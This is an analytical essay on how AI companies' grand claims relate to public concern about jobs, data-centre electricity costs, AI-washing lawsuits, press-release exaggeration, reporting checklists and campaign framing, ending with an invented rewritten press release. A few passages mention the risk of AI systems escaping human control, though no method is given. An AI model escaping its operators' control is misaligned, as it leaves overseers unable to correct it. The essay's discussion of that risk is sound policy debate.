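OpenAI has linked data centres to the arrival of a new era. In a plan for American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) quoted Altman as saying that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". The company added that in free societies infrastructure gets built "because people want or need it".

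The cost first appeared in a July 2024 auction held by PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The auction sets what PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price of this capacity rose more than ninefold, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor later attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres, including some not yet built. The cost began to reach customers' bills in June 2025.

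Whether data centres raise a household's electricity bill depends on whether the region has spare power and on how regulators divide the cost of new plants and lines. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in December 2024 that data centres were paying their fair share under existing rates, but that rapid growth could add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, average prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where electricity demand grew fastest, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

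| | Chatbots and vulnerable users | Data centres and electricity bills |
|---|---|---|
| Early harm | Deaths in Belgium (reported March 2023) and Florida (February 2024) | PJM auction, July 2024; higher bills from June 2025 |
| Early major report | La Libre, March 2023; coverage of the Garcia suit, October 2024 | Virginia's auditors, December 2024 |
| Early binding response | Italy's order, February 2023; New York's law, May 2025 | Indiana's rules for large power users, February 2025; Ohio's, July 2025 |

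Regulators in Indiana and Ohio required large new electricity customers to commit to years of minimum payments, so that households don't pay for power lines that a data centre never uses. These rules came within about a year of the auction. Independent figures on ridesharing drivers' pay took about four years to appear, and a pay rule came later. The ridesharing companies held the data on drivers' earnings, whereas PJM publishes its prices and an independent monitor works out who caused them. Access to data seems to explain the difference in speed better than framing does, since AI companies made much larger claims than Uber.

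Public opposition came quickly too. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, 48 percent of them strongly. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Opposition to data centres was lower in Annenberg's surveys, because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed construction, but it rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer.

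In Gallup's follow-up survey, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, while about a fifth mentioned economic costs of any kind, including higher utility bills. Opposition was only slightly higher among people who worried about energy prices and supply than among those who didn't (73 against 65 percent), but much higher among people who worried about the environment (78 against 52 percent). A distributional harm such as higher bills can therefore be real and still be a minor part of the opposition that ends up limiting it.

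Local objections can be more specific than national polls. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, worried about losing farmland to a $16 billion data centre that the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres despite their very different politics. Early that year, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to cover costs that their data centres would otherwise push onto households. The promises are voluntary, but they concern money and outsiders can check them. Trump instead accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

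### When the companies asked for rules

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in the summer of 2026, is hard to reconcile with the view that grand claims are a way of avoiding oversight. The signatories wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

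In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei complained about the slowness of politics and compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. On 12 September he called for companies to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026).

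The employees' letter is closer to scrutiny than to revolutionary framing because, unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, it identifies a mechanism (AI that does AI research) and somebody who should act. But the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself. The letter also leaves out jobs, electricity and the people who use chatbots today.

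Critics think companies are positioning themselves to write their own rules. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed pacing could make a few companies "indispensable to defining the dangers", since only they have the most advanced systems. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Other critics suspect the companies want publicity. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

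Defenders answer that a company can sincerely want AI development to slow down while continuing its own. They argue that if one laboratory pauses alone, its customers and investors go to a rival, and the technology arrives at about the same time. All the laboratories might prefer a general slowdown, but only a government can ensure one. Laura Weidinger, one of the signatories, said that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, "we better be intentional" about introducing it. Most of the signatories were employees, who had something to lose by publicly contradicting their employers' incentives.

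The capture theory does not easily explain the industry's divisions. Four days before the employees' letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter urging wider use of AI models that anyone can download, and more than 270 had signed it by early August. If promoting fear of AI were simply good business, these companies should have been doing it too, although some of them profit from selling chips and computing to everyone.

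People could learn more from the details of a law than from the speeches. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, with evaluators whom the companies don't choose or pay, would burden the companies that asked for them. A licence required of every small developer, with tests written by the established companies, would fit Scott's account. Congress had passed neither by early December. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported in September that other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate.

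### Despite the claims, because of them, or through experience

The 2023 jump in concern is the change with the clearest timing. During it, Americans were introduced to ChatGPT, heard executives promise a new era, and read two public statements about catastrophe, all within eight months. Direct use can't explain much of the jump, since only about 18 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by that summer. About half now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), while Pew's overall measure of concern has hardly changed.

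Using AI may make people less worried about it. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education, income and other differences. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for use. But people who dislike AI also avoid it, and the survey can't separate that effect from any effect of using AI.

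Worry about AI has grown fastest among young adults, even though most of them use chatbots. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. People this age are looking for the entry-level jobs that Amodei said would disappear. Some may have been frightened by the forecasts and others by a year of unanswered job applications, but Pew didn't ask them which.

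Some evidence suggests that the companies' warnings added to the concern. The American experiments found that pessimistic texts raise worry more than optimistic ones lower it, and executives made many statements of both kinds. But the Dutch panel that Dubèl and colleagues followed through 2023 became slightly more favourable, even though it heard about the same product from the same companies, which suggests that company claims alone did not drive opinion. The questions differed, however, and the Dutch survey began after ChatGPT's release, so it could have missed an early jump in worry.

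Much of the opposition to data centres probably came from hearing about other people's problems with water, noise and bills through news, protests and social media. Most Americans don't live near a large data centre, and opposition rose 12 points in four months, too fast for that many more people to have started living near one. The most extensive count of AI news described earlier stops in December 2024, so it can't show whether coverage of data centres rose before opposition did. Opposition to data centres still looks like the clearest case of direct experience, because it rose while general views of AI stayed flat. Heavy users of AI opposed a local data centre almost as often as people who never used it (60 against 64 percent).

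The safest conclusion from this evidence is that concern about distributional harms grew despite companies' claims, since more people expected job losses even as the promises of abundance continued. The claims plausibly did increase fears about AI in general, especially in 2023. Researchers could separate the effects of experience from those of news coverage by surveying the same people before and after companies announce new data centres. If opposition rises mainly in the towns concerned, experience is the main cause, but if it rises just as much 500 miles away, people are responding to what they read.

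## Norms for making, reporting and answering grand claims

Americans became more worried about AI and jobs despite the companies' promises, so the public can evidently resist grand claims without much help. But scrutiny of particular harms has sometimes come late, as it did with Uber drivers' pay. Better norms of public discussion might shorten such delays. Norms are practices that people keep up because others expect them to, and the only penalty for breaking them is criticism. Companies, reporters and critics could each adopt some of these norms, though researchers have tested few of them.

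### A date, a measure and a named loser

A company that promises a large benefit could state when the benefit should arrive, how it will be measured, and who is likely to lose by it, and later report whether the promise came true. Lyft's John Zimmer did part of this in 2016, when he predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Because he gave a date, everyone can see that he was wrong. But he didn't say who would lose by the change, and no one expected Lyft to return to the subject in public.

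The date and the measure make it harder to dismiss losses as temporary. In the weighting model, the imaginary voter came to favour an AI product once she believed the lost livelihoods would soon return. If the company had told her that displaced workers would earn their old wages again by 2029, she could check in 2029 and change her mind if they did not. Naming the losers would instead affect how much weight she gives their losses, because she would hear about them at the same time as the promise.

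The name given to an affected group has to be narrow enough for someone to count its members. OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 mention workers displaced by AI, which could mean anyone. A researcher could survey "freelance translators who work for British courts" before and after. Amodei's 2025 warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs came fairly close to being this specific.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who read a promise in this form worry more about the losers or ask officials to do more. One good objection to the form is that a company will choose a measure that flatters it, as Uber did when its public reports counted only the most serious categories of sexual assault and misconduct. Somebody else should therefore define the measure and collect the figures. A company that names who will lose may also get worse headlines than a rival that doesn't. Some companies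 honestly don't know who will lose, but they could say so and explain what they did to find out.

### Why the law favours vague promises

American law doesn't require any of this and gives companies some reason to do the opposite. Courts allow puffery because nobody can prove it false. An investor who sues over a company's statements has to show that they misled people about a fact and that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it. Since 1995, a federal statute has also protected listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. A promise of a new era is usually both vague and about the future, so it is doubly hard to challenge in court.

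In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, investors complained that GitLab had overhyped its AI and the demand for it. GitLab sells a platform for writing and securing software. The alleged overhyping came after the company raised the price of its Premium subscription from $19 to $29 a month in April 2023. In March 2024 a disappointing forecast cut the share price by about 21 percent in a day. The disputed statements included "The real promise of AI extends far beyond code creation" and a claim that customers already had 14 AI features.

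The court dismissed the complaint in August 2025 but allowed the investors to amend it. According to Keystone, a consultancy, the court found that the statements were forward-looking or puffery and that the investors hadn't shown falsity or intent. The claim about the 14 features can be checked by counting them, so it presumably passed because nobody showed it was wrong, whereas the sentence about AI's real promise would be hard to prove wrong at all.

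Law360 (2026) concludes from the GitLab ruling that phrases like "we believe" protect the speaker. It also describes a case in which statements containing technical AI terms survived the court's first test but plain English versions did not. A company therefore runs less legal risk when it publicly calls its AI remarkable than when it makes a claim an engineer could check.

A false statement about what a product does now can be grounds for a legal claim. *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (2026), decided by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery, concerned an app meant to diagnose muscle and joint problems. Its founders sent Kevin Kulak a presentation describing a "fully autonomous exercise coach", and he lent the company $250,000. One founder later admitted under oath that there was no working product, only a "vision". McCormick found that the presentation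 had misrepresented the technology. As Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports, she granted partial summary judgment, a sign that Delaware courts won't treat every claim about AI as puffery.

The table lists cases that the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, in one instance, federal prosecutors have brought over similar claims.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
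|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It didn't have that capability | $225,000 penalty, SEC, March 2024 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | It was the world's first "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 settlement, FTC, September 2024 |
| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text | The detector was 98 percent accurate | It was 53 percent accurate on general text | Order to stop unsupported claims, FTC, 2025 |
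| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Fraud charges against the founder, SEC and federal prosecutors, April 2025 |

Lawyers call this kind of overstatement "AI washing". Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) reports suits in federal courts in four states. *Defending AI-washing claims in the new enforcement era* (Ram, 2026) traces the trend from the SEC's first administrative actions in 2024 to a surge of private suits. CRA (2026), a consultancy, counts 87 securities class actions that investors filed over AI statements between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. Some of these will fail, as the GitLab suit did.

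These laws protect people who bought a product or a share. A translator who loses work to an AI system has usually bought neither, so she has no legal claim over the company's promises, even if they are false. Congress could in theory extend the law to predictions about society, but a ban on vague predictions would also apply to campaigners and politicians and would probably violate the First Amendment.

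Regulators can also weaken enforcement for the same reasons that AI's promoters give. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. The agency cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and said the order unduly burdened innovation. A norm that relies on public criticism would at least not depend on which administration is in office.

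### Careful press releases and the news

Companies may fear that a careful announcement will get no coverage. The best evidence on this comes from health research, where university press offices are also tempted to exaggerate.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for claims in the releases and the news that went further than the articles.

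| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News that contained it when the release did | News that contained it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage. Fifty-seven percent of the press releases that overstated a cause led to at least one story, against 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures can't show that press officers misled reporters, because an exciting finding might tempt each of them to exaggerate independently. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern for causal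 claims has held up across several studies, but the one for advice did not replicate.

In a later randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) persuaded nine British press offices to send them releases before publication. For one random selection of releases, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" in place of "increases" when a study had found only a correlation. For a second, overlapping random selection, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse the suggestions, and often did. The final set contained 312 releases, which led to 2,257 news items.

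Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news items when the researchers had suggested new wording for the release and in 52 percent when they hadn't. The whole improvement came from releases that received both kinds of suggestion, and rewording alone made no difference. The main claims in the stories barely changed. With or without the suggested wording, 55 percent of releases got coverage.

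An effect was hard to detect in the trial because most of the other press releases were already cautious. When Adams and colleagues ignored the random assignment and compared releases as the offices issued them, the gap was much larger. Headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of items after a careful release and 32 percent after a careless one. Explicit caveats appeared in 20 percent of news items when the release contained one, and in almost none otherwise. This comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study, so the true effect is probably between 4 and 28 percentage points.

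Even a large improvement in press releases may produce only a modest one in the news. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 percent in early 2014 to 13 percent in early 2015, just after an earlier study of health news came out. If about 70 percent of news items repeat a release's overstatement, and 15 percent add one when the release has none, the share of overstated news should fall by about a quarter, from about 30 percent (0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72) to about 22 percent (0.70 × 13 + 0.15 × 87). The observed share fell from 30 to 20 percent, although that drop wasn't statistically significant.

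The trial's results may not apply to AI companies, because the university press offices volunteered and had no product to sell. The trial also tested words like "may", not a sentence about who would lose money. If news stories repeated such a sentence as often as they repeated the caveats, about one in five would include it, which would still be better than none.

### What reporters can do

Reporters can examine a grand claim before passing it on. They can find a source who has no stake in the product, report what the product does now, and find out who pays for it. The advice about sources is based on newspaper coverage, in which articles that cited only sources with a stake were the most positive.

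The best-known guidance is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) compiled from more than 50 articles in five outlets. Several pitfalls involve revolutionary framing, including calling a product groundbreaking without evidence, comparing it uncritically with electricity or the industrial revolution, and treating company spokespeople as neutral. Others involve the structure of a story, such as leaving a product's limitations to the last paragraphs or introducing the experts who explain them as "skeptics" who can't see its potential.

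*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, an accompanying post by Kapoor and Narayanan on AI as Normal Technology, gives examples. In 2019 The New York Times published a 1,500-word article on Bakpax, software for marking schoolwork. They found 19 problems in the article, which relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. Also in 2019, CNN reported that AI might be as good as specialists at diagnosing disease, although the underlying study had found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices.

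Their warning about performance figures still holds. "98 percent accurate" means little unless the reporter says what the product was tested on, as buyers of Workado's detector discovered. Their advice against implying that AI may soon act without human supervision is out of date, because AI agents now complete long software projects with little supervision, and a reporter who avoided saying so would mislead readers. A description of "what the product does now" therefore needs a date, and often a fresh test.

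The checklist is mainly about accuracy. A reporter could avoid all eighteen pitfalls and accurately describe translation software that works very well without mentioning the translators. One item covers the hidden labour that keeps AI running, but none covers people whose work it replaces or households whose electricity bills go up. To cover them, a newsroom would have to return to the same people over months and ask public bodies for records, which costs much more than calling an outside professor.

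A computer scientist, an investigative reporter and a data journalist wrote the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* lists some of their tips, such as questioning the data behind a system and looking into the company's labour practices. It also quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who says reporters who repeat what a model's makers tell them "end up becoming a PR machine themselves". In 2023, the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook that advises reporters to check companies' claims about the power of their technology. But CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication*, from a research centre on news and technology, concludes that journalists still need clearer guidelines on how to explain AI to the public.

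No study seems to have tested whether newsrooms that adopt such a checklist publish more about harms. Sources without a stake are also hard to find, since a rival's engineer, a professor with a book about AI hype and a charity that raises money to fight AI all have one. Independent researchers may lack access to the system they are supposed to judge. Stating what each source stands to gain is more realistic than looking for a disinterested one.

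Public bodies that buy AI can demand evidence more effectively than reporters, because they can refuse to sign. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) suggests questions for them to ask vendors, such as whether independent evaluations exist and whether a simpler change would do the same job. These are sensible, but the questions about failure concern harm to the organisation. A public body should also ask what happens to people the tool wrongly refuses, and how they can appeal. Coyne's account, written in January 2026, already understated what AI could do, which is a reason to test products rather than rely on anyone's general view of the technology.

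### Counter-frames that people respond to

Critics can answer a grand claim with a competing frame, as Senator Blackburn did when she asked who would protect children if Congress blocked state AI laws. A frame has less effect on people who also hear a competing one, whether it is a company's promise or a critic's warning.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which warnings would move people to act. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call every message important.

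Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, since all three did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and those about mental health and inequality also did poorly, although one unpopular message lowered the mental health average.

Jobs and inequality both concern who loses out, but people responded to jobs, the one they could picture in their own lives. Critics who want to draw attention to a distributional harm should probably talk about a particular job in a particular town.

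The test ranked messages against one another, so the top-ranked message could still be weak. It had no control group, nobody read a company's promise alongside the warnings, and people only reported what they thought would move them. Focus groups also gave reason to doubt the top theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

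Some evidence from outside the survey supports the finding about children. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero, despite years of statements about extinction, until the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine in late August 2025.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about AI catastrophe, but they propose building support for rules by talking about everyday concerns. People who join a campaign to protect their jobs might then get a law about advanced models that does nothing for those jobs. Campaigners should tell people which harm a proposed rule would reduce, for the same reason that companies should say who stands to lose.

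### Advice that may calm the wrong fear

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises campaigners in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, to describe the people involved at every stage, and to present AI as an issue of power and justice. It also recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases, and giving real examples from policing, child welfare and health care. The institute turned this advice into a toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, in August 2026.

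FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people, most of whom took part in online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants in the experiments answered questions after either reading a short message for at least 30 seconds or reading no message. Some messages improved people's understanding that AI can be biased and cause harm. This is reasonable evidence that an explanation can teach people about AI's harms, but no participant had to weigh the explanation against a company's promise. Most of the data also dates from the months around ChatGPT's release, when people knew much less about AI.

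Both bodies of research found that concrete cases are effective. They differ on justice, since Trippenbach and colleagues found messages about inequality among the least persuasive. This may be because FrameWorks mostly measured understanding, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people thought would make them act. A campaigner may need to explain bias to one audience and talk about jobs to another.

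The FrameWorks Institute's advice to tell people that AI isn't conscious could reduce scrutiny of the risk that AI escapes human control. The institute recommends this message partly because it reassured interviewees who feared that AI might take over. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape its operators' control, and many leading researchers think loss of control is a serious danger. Campaigners who follow this advice may persuade people to stop worrying about one real risk in order to discuss another, which is what they accuse AI companies of doing.

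Critics should check their examples as carefully as they want companies to check theirs. The FrameWorks brief says that insurers' software treats patients with low past spending as high-risk and therefore denies them care. In the 2019 Science study that made this problem famous, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that software treated low past spending as a sign of better health. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software scored them as healthier than equally sick white patients, and fewer of them got extra help. The same patients are harmed in both accounts, but a company that spotted the brief's error could use it to dismiss the whole complaint.

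### Treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have also proposed an alternative to the revolutionary framing of AI. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades, as people built products, reorganised workplaces and wrote rules. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant. Their checklist had warned reporters against comparing AI with electricity uncritically, and the essay uses the comparison to argue that such changes spread slowly.

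If readers accept the frame, they can return to ordinary questions about price, error rates and liability. A hospital would judge diagnostic software the way it judges a scanner. The frame also weakens the argument from urgency, since a technology that takes decades to spread leaves time to write rules.

The best-known critics of treating AI as normal are the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress to superintelligence. They argued that AI is profoundly abnormal because professionals had taken up chatbots faster than earlier technologies, and because AI that does AI research could speed up progress inside a few laboratories even if hospitals and courts were slow to adapt. If they are right, treating AI as normal would leave the public unprepared. Late in 2025, people from both sides published a joint list of points they agreed on, including that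 nobody had solved alignment and that companies should have to be open about what they are building.

Employees of the leading laboratories said in 2026 that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's critics on capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how quickly institutions change, and more capable models don't settle that. Nobody seems to have tested whether calling AI normal makes people pay more attention to its harms or just lose interest in it. It could easily make them lose interest, since normal technology is dull.

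### When the product works

Some critics on the left think arguments about hype miss the main problems with AI. Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and argues that these problems would remain without the exaggeration. Its writers, who also wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, ask whom AI is useful to and for what.

The US State Department uses AI to find foreign students whose speech it dislikes and cancel their visas. The software will flag the wrong people. If the aim is to deport many people and frighten the rest, these mistakes don't prevent that, because anyone might be next. In that case, a fact-checker who proved the software inaccurate would miss why officials were using it.

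Their argument about wages is closer to the usual concerns about AI companies. An employer can use AI to hold down pay without replacing anybody, because workers who think they are replaceable will accept less. The software doesn't have to be as good as the workers. Cheap furniture took much of the market from better furniture, and cheap AI tutoring could do the same to human tutors. An executive's prediction that AI will do most office work sounds like a sales pitch to investors and a threat to office workers.

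This is a strong objection to any norm that judges claims only by whether they are true. The writers give no figures on wages, so the size of the effect is unknown, and they admit they don't know which words would serve critics better. Their suggestions, such as "Techno-Taylorism", will mean little to most people, and the message test gives no reason to expect abstract terms to work well.

Requiring a company to name the people its product will hurt answers part of the objection, because the requirement applies even if the product works perfectly. But a company could announce that 5,000 call-centre workers will lose their jobs by 2028 and go ahead anyway. Disclosure helps the workers only if a union, a court or a legislature can act on it. The technologists who wrote to Congress about cryptocurrency had a similar problem, because they described the harm well but proposed no law.

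### Grand claims that turn out to be true

A norm against grand claims would have discouraged some that turned out to be true. In 2020 most people would have dismissed a company's promise that AI would soon reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but AI systems did so in 2025. Scientists who expect a catastrophe may not know when it will come. A rule requiring every prediction to include a date would silence them, but not an advertiser who made up a date.

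Asking speakers to add detail to their claims is better than asking them to drop the claims. Speakers who can't give a date can say what they would expect to see first and what would change their minds. A researcher who fears loss of control could say which test results would make her more or less worried. These details also protect listeners from claims that no result could count against, like the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype.

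People who say a technology is overrated should follow the same rule. A critic who says that AI will never do a certain job should specify the task and a date, because confident dismissals can mislead the public as much as confident promises. Reporters who believed in 2022 that AI had stalled were poorly placed to warn anyone about what happened next.

Small organisations would find these norms harder to meet. OpenAI can pay for an evaluation of its forecasts, but a start-up or a tenants' group may have nobody to do one. The amount of evidence expected should therefore increase with the size of the claim and the speaker's resources.

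### One announcement, rewritten

Suppose a company called Tessaly (invented for this example) sells an AI system that answers the telephone in doctors' surgeries. Its first draft of an announcement reads:

> Today we begin a new era in health care. Tessaly will end the wait for a doctor, free every surgery from the telephone and give millions of people the care they deserve. This is the biggest change in medicine since penicillin.

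None of this would interest a court, and a reporter could do little with it except repeat it or mock it. A version that follows the norms is longer:

> Tessaly answers the telephone in doctors' surgeries and books appointments. We tested it in 40 surgeries from March to August 2026. Callers waited two minutes on average, down from eleven. Tessaly failed to recognise 9 of 600 emergencies, while receptionists in 40 similar surgeries missed 6 of 600. By December 2028 we expect 2,000 surgeries to use Tessaly and to cut their receptionists from about 10,000 to about 7,000. We will pay everyone who loses their job three months' wages. Most of them will be women over 50 who work part-time. Every December a university team, paid by the health ministry, will publish the waiting times, the missed emergencies and the number of receptionists. We believe that systems like ours will one day change medicine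 as much as penicillin did. We can't say when, and no surgery should buy Tessaly because of that belief.

Tessaly has kept its grand claim, but readers now have other evidence to judge the product by. A reporter can call one of the 40 test surgeries and ask its doctors about the nine emergencies the system missed. She can also estimate what the results would mean across 2,000 surgeries. The test surgeries handled 15 emergencies each in six months, so 2,000 would handle about 60,000 a year. Tessaly missed 1.5 percent of emergencies and the receptionists missed 1 percent. If that gap is real, the system would miss about 300 more emergencies a year than people would. But with only 600 emergency calls on each side, the gap could easily be due to chance.

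A critic would do better to cite the 300 callers than to give a general warning about AI in medicine, as long as she mentioned the uncertainty. She could ask the regulator to require a larger trial before more surgeries sign up. The receptionists' union could bargain over the three months' wages, which is not much for a woman who may not find another job at 58.

The forecast of 7,000 receptionists still comes from Tessaly, which has an interest in making it look high. In December 2028, anyone will be able to compare the forecast with the number of receptionists still at work.
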